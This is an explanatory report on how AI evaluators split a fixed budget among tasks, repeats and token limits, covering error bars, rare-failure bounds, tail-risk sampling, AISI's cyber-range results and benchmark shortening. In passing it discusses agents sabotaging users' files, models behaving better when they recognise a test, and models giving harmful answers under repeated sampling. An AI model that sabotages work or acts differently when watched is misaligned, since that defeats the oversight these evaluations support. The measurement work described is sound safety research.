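An evaluator with a fixed sum to spend has to divide it among tasks, repeats and the length of each attempt:

B = N × k × c

Running k trials on each of N tasks costs N × k × c, where c is the average cost of one attempt, and this total must fit within the budget B. The cost of an attempt depends largely on the token budget. With $5,000 and attempts that cost $10 each, an evaluator can run 500 tasks once, 100 tasks five times, or 10 tasks fifty times. If she allows longer attempts that cost $50 each, she can afford only 100 attempts in total.

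More tasks give a better idea of how the model would do on similar problems. More trials show how consistent it is, and longer attempts help show whether it failed for lack of ability or lack of tokens.

### More tasks or more repeats?

An average score is uncertain for two reasons. Some tasks are harder than others, so a different sample of tasks would give a different average, and the model may also pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two:

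variance of the average = V_between / N + V_within / (N × k)

V_between is the variance of the true success rates across tasks. V_within is the variance between trials of the same task, averaged over the tasks. Doubling the number of tasks halves both terms, while doubling the number of trials per task halves only the second.

In Miller's example, the tasks' success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, which makes V_between 1/12 and V_within 1/6. Running each task twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third, and running it six times cuts it by five-ninths. No number of trials can cut it by more than two-thirds. The next table applies the same example to a budget of 500 attempts.

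| Tasks | Trials per task | Standard error for similar tasks in general | Standard error for these tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 2.2 points | 1.8 points |
| 100 | 5 | 3.4 points | 1.8 points |
| 50 | 10 | 4.5 points | 1.8 points |
| 10 | 50 | 9.3 points | 1.8 points |

The last two columns correspond to a distinction in NIST's *New Report*, which announced a guide to statistical models for AI evaluation in February 2026. "Generalized accuracy" is how well a model would do on the wider population of similar questions, and "benchmark accuracy" is how well it does on the test questions. For benchmark accuracy, the first term of the formula disappears, so only the total number of attempts matters. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

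New tasks are therefore a better use of the budget than repeated runs, but safety evaluators often can't get them. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, only six tasks in the institute's main cyber set would take a human expert eight hours or more. AISI also had only two cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks for an agent to attack. Building another range takes specialists' time, so AISI ran each one ten times.

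Ten runs can show that an attack is possible, but they give only a rough estimate of its success rate. A version of Claude Mythos Preview completed one range, The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. If both models had a true success rate of 45%, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. More runs could settle which model is better on this network, but not which would do better on a different one.

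Repeating questions is more useful when comparing two models on the same test, because differences in difficulty between the questions partly cancel out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that most of the remaining noise usually comes from models answering the same question differently each time. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that score about 50% must differ by 11 points for a comparison of their total scores to tell them apart. Comparing them question by question and averaging many answers to each question reduces that to 2 to 4 points.

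### Giving more repeats to uncertain tasks

An evaluator can repeat some tasks more often than others. If a model's success rate on a task is p, the standard deviation of a single attempt is √(p(1 − p)). The standard deviation is 0.5 for a task the model passes half the time and about 0.1 for one it passes 99% of the time. Neyman allocation, a method from survey statistics, assigns trials in proportion to the standard deviation, so the first task would get about five times as many trials as the second.

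Nobody knows the success rates beforehand, so *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) runs a small pilot on every task and uses the results to divide the rest of the budget. But a very small pilot can mislead. A model that solves a task 20% of the time will fail both trials of a two-trial pilot 64% of the time, and the task will then seem to need no more attempts.

*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses agreement between repeated runs to narrow the error bars. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, this method gave narrower error bars than random sampling in 15 of 16 model configurations, with 1,100 outputs for each. The median reduction in width was 30.6%, about what doubling the number of outputs would achieve.

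Evaluators can also stop early. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes optstop, a free tool that ends repeated trials once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In tests on public benchmarks, it saved between 57% and 97% of the planned trials without affecting the scores, though the saving depends on how many trials were planned. The accompanying paper, *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), warns that the tool's error bars may be too narrow when success rates are close to 0% or 100%. Stopping early is riskiest when success is rare, because a single success may be what the evaluator is looking for, so optstop requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%.

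### Behaviour that never appears in the test

Safety evaluators often want to show that a model hardly ever does something, such as sabotaging a user's files. If it does so with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no case in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

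The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If 300 runs produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. With 3,000 runs, it is about 0.1%.

In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a post from March 2026, the average run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60.

| Runs with no case | Upper bound on the rate | Cost at $10 a run | Cost at $60 a run |
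|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | $300 | $1,800 |
| 300 | 1% | $3,000 | $18,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $30,000 | $180,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | $300,000 | $1,800,000 |

These costs are for one model in one scenario. A 0.1% bound is also not very reassuring for a popular agent, because a million runs could still include 1,000 incidents.

Spreading the runs over many scenarios weakens the conclusion about each one. If an evaluator runs 100 scenarios three times each and sees no misbehaviour, she can conclude that the average rate is below about 1%. But in any single scenario the true rate could be as high as 63%, because an agent with that rate would still behave well in all three runs 5% of the time.

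The calculation assumes that the grader recognises every case. If it catches only 80% of them, the bound from 300 clean runs rises from 1% to 1.25%. The runs also have to resemble real use, and repeating them will not help if the model behaves better because it recognises the test.

### Estimating rare behaviour from fewer runs

A model that refuses a harmful request once may not refuse it every time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests under greedy decoding, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them when sampled 10,000 times per request. Some of the requests in that 74.0% may be counted because of errors by the LLM judge. A judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 on average would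 flag at least one in 10,000 safe answers about 63% of the time.

To avoid drawing so many samples, the researchers used importance sampling. They created an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activations, sampled answers from that version, and corrected for the change:

estimated rate = average of h(x) × p(x) / q(x)

For each answer x, h(x) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the probability that the original model would write it, and q(x) is the probability that the sampling procedure would produce it. Suppose the original model writes a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and the unsafe version used for sampling writes it once in 10. Each appearance of the answer then counts as p(x)/q(x), or 0.001, of a case. If it appears in 50 of 500 samples, the estimated rate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 0.01%.

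Angell and colleagues matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. With direct sampling, 500 samples would contain no instance of a behavior that rare about 95% of the time, and would then show only that its rate is probably below 0.6%. But the method needs access to the model's internals, so an outsider can't use it on a closed model. The researchers also found that harmless-looking changes to a prompt's wording could change the rate by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to the rate for another.

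Checking such estimates also takes a lot of computation. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) compared several methods, including that of Angell and colleagues, and drew 1,048,576 ordinary samples in one experiment to get a reference value. The resulting rate of 0.00124% corresponds to 13 cases, a count with a standard error of about 28%, so the reference value was still rough.

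*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a method for closed models that searches step by step for prompts that provoke more severe behaviour and tracks how probable those prompts are. The paper uses it to estimate, with as few as 200 evaluations, how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 consume excessive computing resources. The estimates apply to prompts drawn from RareTrap's own distribution, which may differ greatly from what users type.

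An evaluator who only wants to find failures can focus on the scenarios most likely to reveal them. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026), an adaptive method chose each trial of a customer-service agent based on earlier results. With 50 trials, it achieved 86.1% of the best possible score for finding serious failures, compared with 24.9% when the trials were spread evenly. The developer can then fix those failures, but the share of trials that failed would overstate how often the agent fails in general.

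### AISI's experiments with large token budgets

Longer attempts leave less money for tasks and repeats, so it matters how much the extra length changes the results. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested this at AISI with six models: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. The models could submit answers repeatedly. In one condition they received feedback on whether each answer was right, and in the other they received only confirmation that the software had saved it. Each model made five attempts at every task in each condition.

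The researchers also reused results from two cyber benchmarks, which brought the total to 12 models. The last column below is the number of tasks times five attempts times the token limit.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Tasks | Token limit per attempt | Most tokens per model and condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 86 | 10 million | 4.3 billion |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 100 | 30 million | 15 billion |
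| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 12 | 10 million | 0.6 billion |
| HealthBench | Medical advice | 100 | 10 million | 5 billion |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 100 | 5 million | 2.5 billion |
| Cyber CTFs | Short hacking challenges | 71 | 50 million | 17.8 billion |
| The Last Ones | Attack on a simulated network | 1 | 100 million | 0.5 billion |

Running SWE-Bench Pro on one model in one condition can use up to 15 billion tokens, which would cost $7,500 even at GPT-5.5's discounted price for cached input. The limit for all six models, both conditions and the five main benchmarks is about 329 billion tokens.

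The experiment used fewer tokens than this because many attempts ended early. Attempts in both conditions stopped if the model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row, and attempts with feedback also stopped at the first fully correct answer. On SWE-Bench Pro with feedback, only 0.3% of attempts ran out of tokens.

Even an evaluation on this scale leaves a lot of uncertainty. Under Miller's assumptions about difficulty, five attempts at each of 100 tasks give a standard error of 3.4 points, and five attempts at each of 12 tasks give 9.9 points. An evaluation with a single range cannot measure how much results differ from one network to another.

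Extra tokens helped a lot on some benchmarks. On FrontierMath, raising the limit from 1 million tokens, a common choice, to 10 million improved scores by 11.7 points on average, or between one and two of the 12 problems. The gain varied widely between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, raising the limit from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added 11.9 points.

The gains on the two coding benchmarks looked small (1.3 points on TerminalBench and 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro) because evaluators already allow many tokens on them. AISI's *More compute, more capability* starts from a lower budget and finds that raising it from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on coding tasks by about 25%.

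HealthBench is the clearest counter-example. All six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens, and raising the limit to 10 million added only 0.3 points. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an exploit. The models in this test had no tools and nothing to check their medical advice against. McFadyen and colleagues add that the scaffold or the LLM judge may also have held the scores down. With this set-up, an evaluator would do better to spend the money on more medical questions.

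### What low token limits hide

On AISI's cyber tasks, low token limits had a much larger effect. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit was 10 million tokens or more. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model AISI tested could complete it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises roughly with the time the task would take a person. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for safety.

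The token limit affects estimates of a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. In AISI's figures, which use an 80% success rate, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to 14. METR's main measure uses a 50% success rate.

The upper estimate of 14 hours is uncertain because it exceeds the longest task in the set AISI described earlier in 2026, which took 12 hours. For most tasks, AISI had also relied on experts' guesses of how long a person would need instead of timing anyone.

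The token limit also affects how fast models appear to improve, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the preceding year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, which shortens the estimated doubling time by more than a third.

AISI nevertheless kept the 2.5-million limit for tracking progress. The limit makes new results comparable with old ones, and without it the latest models succeed so often that their time horizons cannot be calculated. A low limit is reasonable for that purpose, but the result does not show the most a model can do.

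Low-budget results also show what an attacker with little money could achieve. But an average run under the higher limit of 50 million tokens costs about $10, which many attackers could afford.

### Cutting a stored run short

An evaluator doesn't need a separate run for every token limit. If the log of a long attempt records when the agent first succeeded, she can work out whether it would have succeeded under any lower limit. McFadyen and colleagues write this as

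S(t) = s if κ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

where s is the attempt's final score, κ is the number of tokens the agent had used when it first reached that score, and t is the lower limit. Averaging S(t) over all attempts gives the benchmark score at every value of t.

Suppose an agent makes five attempts at a task, each with a limit of 50 million tokens. Three succeed, after 0.8 million, 6 million and 31 million tokens, and two fail. The success rate is 20% with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, 40% with 10 million and 60% with 50 million. All three rates can be computed from the same five logs without further inference, though each rests on only five attempts.

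Cutting a long attempt short can understate what an agent could do with a smaller budget if the agent knew its token limit. An agent with 50 million tokens may explore for the first 5 million, whereas one with only 5 million may immediately try the most obvious solution. The same problem arises if the scaffold changes its behaviour as the limit approaches, for example by telling the agent to finish.

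The evaluator also needs something to grade at the point where they cut the log. In a hacking challenge, the log records when the agent captured the password. If the agent edits a program for hours, the program may have passed the tests at some stage, but the evaluator can't tell when unless the log includes earlier versions of the code.

Scores also depend on the scoring rule. McFadyen and colleagues plot the score of the best answer so far, even if the model later replaces it with a worse one. In the condition without feedback, counting only the first or last answer lowered scores on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, but not on SWE-Bench Pro.

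A stored run can't show what would have happened with a higher limit. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tried to forecast research agents' eventual performance from the first 5% to 20% of a single run. None of the forecasting methods beat assuming that the score would stay the same. Several runs together were more useful for judging which tasks still had room for improvement.

In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues could tell successive generations of models apart using only 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens. The full evaluation used five runs on each of 107 tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens. But it was hard to predict which new tasks newer models would solve, so short runs can help rank models without showing everything the best one can do.

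### A few long attempts or many short ones?

An evaluator with a fixed number of tokens can give an agent one long attempt or several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues used their stored runs to compare one attempt allowed the whole budget with ten attempts allowed a tenth of it each. They counted the ten attempts as a success if any of them succeeded.

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total tokens at which ten attempts pull ahead |
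|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |

On the last three benchmarks, short attempts pulled ahead only near the top of the tested range, where even a tenth of the budget is a lot of tokens. Their advantage was also smaller for newer models. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

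The user also has to recognise which of the ten attempts succeeded. This is easy for a hacker, because an exploit either works or doesn't, but much harder for a patient with ten pieces of medical advice. On HealthBench, part of the gain may come from errors by the LLM judge. The researchers found that these errors were large but about as often too generous as too harsh. They cancel out in an average, but can raise the result when only the best of ten scores counts.

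Jorgensen and colleagues argue that short attempts can't replace long ones in general. They found that an agent's successful runs of the same task use relatively similar numbers of tokens. If a task usually takes about 5 million tokens, ten attempts of 1 million each will probably all fail.

Smaller experiments also show that models can do better by building on their earlier work, given enough tokens. In *Interaction Scaling* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 worked on 15 hard programming tasks. With 1,000 tokens in total, choosing the best of several independent answers solved 80.0% of the tasks, and repeatedly revising one answer in response to feedback solved 57.8%. With 5,000 tokens, revising solved 93.3% and independent answers 77.8%. For agents that search for information, *Cost-effective Agent Test-Time Scaling* finds that a single long attempt tends to explore too little, while parallel attempts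 repeat the same tool calls.

Much of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. An evaluator needs long runs to find out whether a model can carry out a difficult attack, but many runs to show that an agent rarely misbehaves. With $3,000, she could afford 300 runs at $10 each. If the cost fell in proportion to the token limit, she could instead afford 6,000 runs of 2.5 million tokens each. If no run showed misbehaviour, the larger sample would lower the upper bound on its rate from 1% to 0.05%, but only for misbehaviour that appears early. The shorter runs would miss an agent that starts breaking rules after hours of failure.

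The security company Irregular, which worked with AISI on the March study, proposes choosing the limit with the lowest cost per success. As the limit increases, this cost first falls, because very short attempts rarely succeed, and then rises, because very long attempts mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. This is a sensible way to avoid waste, but that limit may still be too low for the hardest tasks, and an attacker who values one success highly may pay more than the minimum.

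AISI now tests leading models at several budgets and reserves the largest for the hardest tasks. It is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether a model has stopped solving new tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to calculate how many items they need before starting, but it leaves open whether using cheaper versions of an evaluation counts as good practice.

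### What published reports disclose

Readers often can't tell how an evaluator divided the budget. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 published sources on their seven benchmarks, including research papers, leaderboards and the system cards that companies publish about new models.

| Detail | Share of sources that don't report it |
|---|---|
| Limit on the number of turns | 93% |
| Limit on cost | 93% |
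| Limit on time | 77% |
| Limit on tokens | 69% |
| Number of attempts per task | 56% |
| Number of answers allowed per attempt | 46% |

Some of these gaps are harmless, since an evaluator who limits tokens may have no reason to also limit turns. But if no limits are recorded at all, a reader can't tell whether a model stopped on its own or ran out of budget.

Companies vary in whether they report token limits and numbers of attempts. According to the survey, OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Thinking give neither for HealthBench. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 reports five attempts per task on TerminalBench but no token limit. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview reports five attempts and a limit of 1 million tokens.

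AISI now reports its own inference budgets in more detail. The survey found no token limits or attempt counts for the cyber challenges in AISI's 2024 reports on OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AISI's 2026 reports give limits of 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and five to ten attempts per challenge. For The Last Ones, they give limits of 10 million to 100 million tokens, five to ten attempts, and a cost of about $80.

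The number of attempts matters most when a model fails every one. Its reported success rate is 0% however many attempts were made, but the true rate could still be as high as 45% after five failures, 26% after ten, and 1% after 300.

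## How much can be saved by running fewer items or reusing old outputs?

Evaluators can also save money by running a new model on only part of a benchmark and estimating the rest, or by reusing outputs someone else has stored. On some question-and-answer benchmarks, a well-chosen 1% of the items gives a score within about 2 points of the full benchmark score, but the savings are much smaller for agent evaluations.

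### How a few items can stand in for a benchmark

Many benchmark items are redundant, because models that get one right usually get certain others right too. Stored item-level results from earlier models reveal these patterns. Item response theory, which testing organisations use for exams such as the SAT and GRE, describes them with a formula. In the version used by Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, the probability that a model answers an item correctly is

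p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(αθ − β)))

where θ is the model's ability and β reflects the item's difficulty. The item's discrimination, α, controls how sharply the chance of a right answer rises with ability. To allow for several kinds of ability, θ and α can each be a list of numbers.

The method has four steps:

1. Fit α and β for every item, using the stored results of earlier models.
2. Group items with similar values and choose one from each group, weighted by the group's size.
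3. Run the new model on the chosen items and find the θ that best explains its answers.
4. Use the formula to predict how it would do on the other items, and add those predictions to the observed results.

Polo and colleagues then average this prediction with the weighted score on the chosen items. The weighted score varies more by chance but doesn't depend on the formula being right, so it counts for more in the average when there are more items or when the formula has predicted earlier models badly.

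### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical benchmark has 1,000 items, all with α = 1. Earlier models' results show that 400 items are easy (β = −1), 400 are medium (β = 1) and 200 are hard (β = 3). An evaluator runs a new model on 20 of the medium items, and it gets 10 right. A 50% chance of success means that θ equals β, so the model's estimated ability is 1. The formula then gives it an 88.1% chance on each easy item and 11.9% on each hard one. The expected number of right answers is:

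- 10 from the 20 medium items it answered
- 190 from the other 380 medium items
- 352 from the 400 easy items
- 24 from the 200 hard items

The total is 576, so the predicted score is 57.6%, even though the model got only 50% of its own items right.

The evaluator chose medium items because they are the most informative about this model. With α = 1, an item's information about ability is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a medium item and 0.105 for an easy or hard one.

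The estimate is still rough. If the model had answered 12 items correctly instead of 10, the prediction would have been 64.1%. The prediction's standard error is about 7 points, compared with 11 points for the plain score on 20 random items.

The prediction also depends on the new model resembling the earlier ones. If it gets only 60% of the easy items right, its true score is 46.4%, and the results on the 20 medium items would not reveal the error.

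### Flash-HELM and tinyBenchmarks

The first large savings came from using fewer items. In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) found that a tenth of HELM's examples gave nearly the same ranking of models as the full set. Removing whole types of task was much riskier because the ranking depended heavily on which types HELM included.

The Flash-HELM method starts with a sample size of 20 and can increase it to 50, 200, 1,000 and finally the maximum. It stops as soon as the model is clearly too weak for the next tier of the ranking. On seven models not used to design it, the method gave ranks close to HELM's with up to 200 times less computation.

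Running fewer items saves the most on weak models, whose exact rank matters little. Flash-HELM accepts an error of up to four places for models ranked 20th or lower, but a model that might rank first needs the largest sample. Even the full benchmark could not reliably separate the top two models. Their order depended on whether a weaker third model was included, because HELM ranked models by how often they beat the others.

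For *tinyBenchmarks*, Polo and colleagues collected stored results for 395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They fitted their method to three-quarters of them and tested it on the rest. Estimating MMLU scores from 100 items instead of roughly 14,000 gave an average error of about 2 percentage points, even when the test models were the most recent ones. In a test on randomly chosen models, the error exceeded 4 points for only one, which had a very low score.

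Careful selection accounts for only part of this 140-fold saving. For a model that scores 65%, 100 random items would give an average error of about 3.8 points, and about 400 would reduce it to 1.9. Choosing the items well therefore cuts the number needed by a factor of about four, and the rest of the saving comes from accepting a less precise score.

An error of 2 points is often acceptable during development. Hugging Face gives the example of Pythia, a family of 16 models with 154 saved training stages each, or 2,464 versions. Running MMLU on every version would take about 34 million answers, compared with 246,400 for a 100-item test. But 100 items are far too few to show that two models are equally good. Singh calculated, as described earlier, that it would take more than 2,000 items to confirm that a compressed model was within 2 points of the original.

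### Choosing items during the test

An adaptive test chooses each item based on the model's earlier answers. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) and *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) both do this. After each answer, the software updates its estimate of θ and picks the item that should be most informative at that level. In the worked example, a model that kept passing medium items would start to get hard ones.

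An adaptive test can also stop early, once the differences between models are statistically clear. In *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026), this took 32% fewer items and cost 39% less than adaptive tests of a fixed length.

*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a review of 119 papers on shortening benchmarks, notes that adaptive tests can take longer to run because the software has to wait for one answer before choosing the next item. It also notes that different models get different items, which makes their results harder to compare and reproduce, so the evaluator should record the sequence of items each model got. If two models are nearly equal, an adaptive test may still need almost the whole benchmark to tell them apart.

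Some researchers try to skip entire benchmarks. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a model's missing scores from its known ones and examines what makes the predictions unreliable across 133 benchmarks. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) studies prediction when few models have taken a test and they may have answered different questions, including prediction for a model that has never been run on the task. Such forecasts can help an evaluator decide what to run first, but they are weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill, because a new model may be unusually good at one thing.

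Evaluators can also use item difficulties to learn more from a full run. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues at NIST (2026) fitted statistical models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. Their approach measured uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods and also estimated each item's difficulty.

### Agent benchmarks are harder to shorten

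Agent benchmarks often have fewer than 100 tasks, and results depend on the scaffold as well as the model. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposes running new agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts passed. This removes 44% to 70% of the tasks and cuts the cost of a run by a factor of roughly 1.8 to 3.3. Hugging Face puts the saving at a factor of 2 to 3.5.

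The next table shows how well the shortened benchmarks preserved the ranking of agents, averaged over several tests. A rank correlation of 1 means the order is identical. The random subsets have the same number of tasks as the filtered ones.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Tasks kept | Correlation with filter | Average random subset | Worst random subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 39 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.962 |
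| GAIA | 165 | 82 | 0.946 | 0.938 | 0.872 |
| USACO | 307 | 93 | 0.938 | 0.924 | 0.700 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 50-task version | 50 | 21 | 0.920 | 0.903 | 0.695 |
| τ-Bench Airline | 50 | 28 | 0.944 | 0.860 | 0.708 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 15 | 0.901 | 0.780 | 0.588 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 95 | 0.921 | 0.808 | 0.543 |

On the first four benchmarks, the filter did little or no better than an average random subset. Its main advantage there is avoiding an unlucky draw. The correlations are also inflated, because the selected tasks count towards the full score too. Most of these benchmarks used one attempt per task, so a lucky pass could raise an agent's rank in both the short and the full version.

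The agents' actual scores were harder to predict. Ndzomga measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation in scores that a prediction explains. With the best selection method for each benchmark, R² averaged 0.90 when Ndzomga left one agent out of the fitting, but 0.65 when he left out every agent with a particular scaffold. On Online Mind2Web, R² fell below zero, meaning the predictions were worse than using the average score for every agent.

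Ndzomga estimates that the filter would save a median of about $10 per agent on τ-Bench Airline and $189 on Online Mind2Web, assuming that cost is proportional to the number of tasks. If the remaining tasks take more steps than the ones removed, the saving will be smaller.

Someone also has to run enough agents on the full benchmark to find out which tasks to keep. Ndzomga suggests at least five to ten. If an evaluator pays for ten full runs only to choose the tasks, and then saves 58% on each later run, the savings cover the initial cost after 18 more agents. Stored results can remove that cost, so Ndzomga asks benchmark operators to publish a simple table with one row for each agent on each task.

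The filter needs enough tasks of medium difficulty. SciCode had only four among its 65, and the correlation fell to 0.736.

Hugging Face found no general way to shorten benchmarks that involve training models. For example, testing one new design on The Well, a collection of 16 physics and biology datasets, requires training it with five settings on each dataset. At 12 hours per training run, that takes 960 GPU-hours. Omitting a dataset would save money but leave that subject untested.

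### When the new model differs from the old ones

Every method that relies on earlier models' results works less well when the new model behaves differently from them. Polo and colleagues tested theirs on 40 models specialised for subjects such as coding, biology and finance. Grouping items by which earlier models got them right became much less accurate, while grouping them by their item response values became only slightly less accurate. The researchers still expected larger errors for models that fail easy questions but pass hard ones, and after models' abilities improve rapidly.

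Ling and colleagues report that random sampling can do about as well as more complex methods when new models are much stronger than the models used to fit those methods. Ndzomga found that the selected agent tasks became less suitable over three and a half months as agents improved. After a sudden jump in ability, evaluators need to do a new full run and perhaps select new tasks.

The fitting may also be unreliable. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* warns that AI researchers often have too few models for it, and that a formula giving each model a single ability may not suit the benchmark. OpenEval has results from 444 models, but each dataset has results from only 11 to 252 of them. If a dataset has only 11 models and none solved an item, the results can't show whether the item is slightly too hard for those models or impossible.

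A random sample can correct for a poor prediction. Suppose the evaluator takes the earlier model, whose predicted score was 57.6% and whose true score was 46.4%, and runs it on 200 items drawn at random from the whole benchmark. The formula predicts 115 right answers, but the model gets 93. The prediction was 11 points too high on the sample, so she lowers the estimate for the full benchmark to 46.6%. The corrected estimate still has a standard error of about 3 points, but it no longer depends on the new model resembling the old ones. A poor formula requires a larger sample for the same precision.

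### Rankings, levels and rare failures

A shortened test can rank models correctly and still be unsuitable for a safety decision. Suppose three agents complete 20%, 40% and 60% of a set of hacking tasks. A shortened test that scores them at 50%, 70% and 90% puts them in the right order and preserves the gaps between them. But if the developer has promised extra safeguards for any agent that completes more than half of the tasks, the test would wrongly put the second agent above that limit.

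Ndzomga argues that faulty tasks, faulty graders and the choice of scaffold already distort full benchmark scores, and that these problems affect rankings less. That is a good reason to use short tests for leaderboards. But safety evaluators usually need to know whether a model can do something dangerous at all, or how often it fails, and they can't learn either from a ranking. Ndzomga also advises against using the filter for claims about absolute ability.

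The filter drops tasks that fewer than 30% of earlier attempts passed, because they add more noise than information to a ranking. It would therefore drop a cyberattack that every previous agent failed to complete, even though a new agent's first success at it might be the most important result of the evaluation.

Rare failures are easy to miss too. If an agent would sabotage the user's work in 5 of 1,000 test scenarios, a random subset of 100 would leave out all five about 59% of the time. Using old results to choose the scenarios might be worse, because scenarios in which every earlier agent behaved well seem uninformative.

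A sensible compromise is to use the short version for routine comparisons during development, then run every hard or safety-critical task before release. This saves less, but it avoids relying on predictions where mistakes matter most.

### What would it cost to reproduce the public results?

Reusing stored results can avoid inference altogether. Batzner and colleagues estimated the cost of reproducing the roughly 230,000 results in the shared collection Every Eval Ever. For every result, they assumed the same small benchmark as in the earlier storage estimate, with 1,000 questions and 20-token answers. Two of their three estimates also include 60% more tokens for an LLM judge.

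| Assumption | Input and output price per million tokens | Cost per result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very cheap model, no judge | $0.10 and $0.40 | $0.018 | $4,140 |
| Mid-priced model with a judge | $3 and $15 | $0.96 | $220,800 |
| Expensive model with a judge | $5 and $25 | $1.60 | $368,000 |

IBM Research's figure of "up to $370,000" comes from the last row. The estimate excludes agent evaluations, reasoning models, repeated runs, failed attempts, long benchmarks, code execution and human labelling. Batzner and colleagues call it conservative and say that including these would raise the cost by orders of magnitude.

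The total depends heavily on answer length. If every model wrote 5,000 tokens per question instead of 20, the total at the highest prices would be about $29 million, even without a judge. On the other hand, the $368,000 estimate includes a high model price and the cost of a judge for every result, although the collection includes small models and benchmarks that need no judge.

The cost of reproducing the collection also differs from the amount that sharing has saved, because nobody would have rerun some of these results.

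### Sharing one expensive run

Hugging Face describes an AI company, a university group, an auditor and a journalist each paying to run the same evaluation. If the evaluation is PaperBench, which costs about $9,500 a run, the four spend about $38,000 in total.

Suppose instead that the company runs the evaluation once and publishes the full logs. The university group grades the stored attempts again with another judge, for about $1,320 if that judge costs the same as o3-mini. The auditor recalculates the totals and error bars, and the journalist reads some of the attempts, neither of which requires inference. Together they spend about $10,800, or 72% less, not counting the staff time needed to prepare and study the logs.

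But all four groups then depend on a single run. They could instead spend the original $38,000 on four runs and share them all. Each group would have four runs for the price of one, which would halve the standard error caused by variation between runs. More runs would not reduce the uncertainty from testing only 20 papers.

Hugging Face argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods for shortening benchmarks combined, but gives no calculation. Using a result twice halves its cost per user, which is similar to what Ndzomga's filter saves on agents and much less than the savings on question-and-answer tests. The argument is stronger for benchmarks that involve training, since there is no general way to shorten those. Reusing results also keeps every task, and evaluators can combine it with a shorter test.

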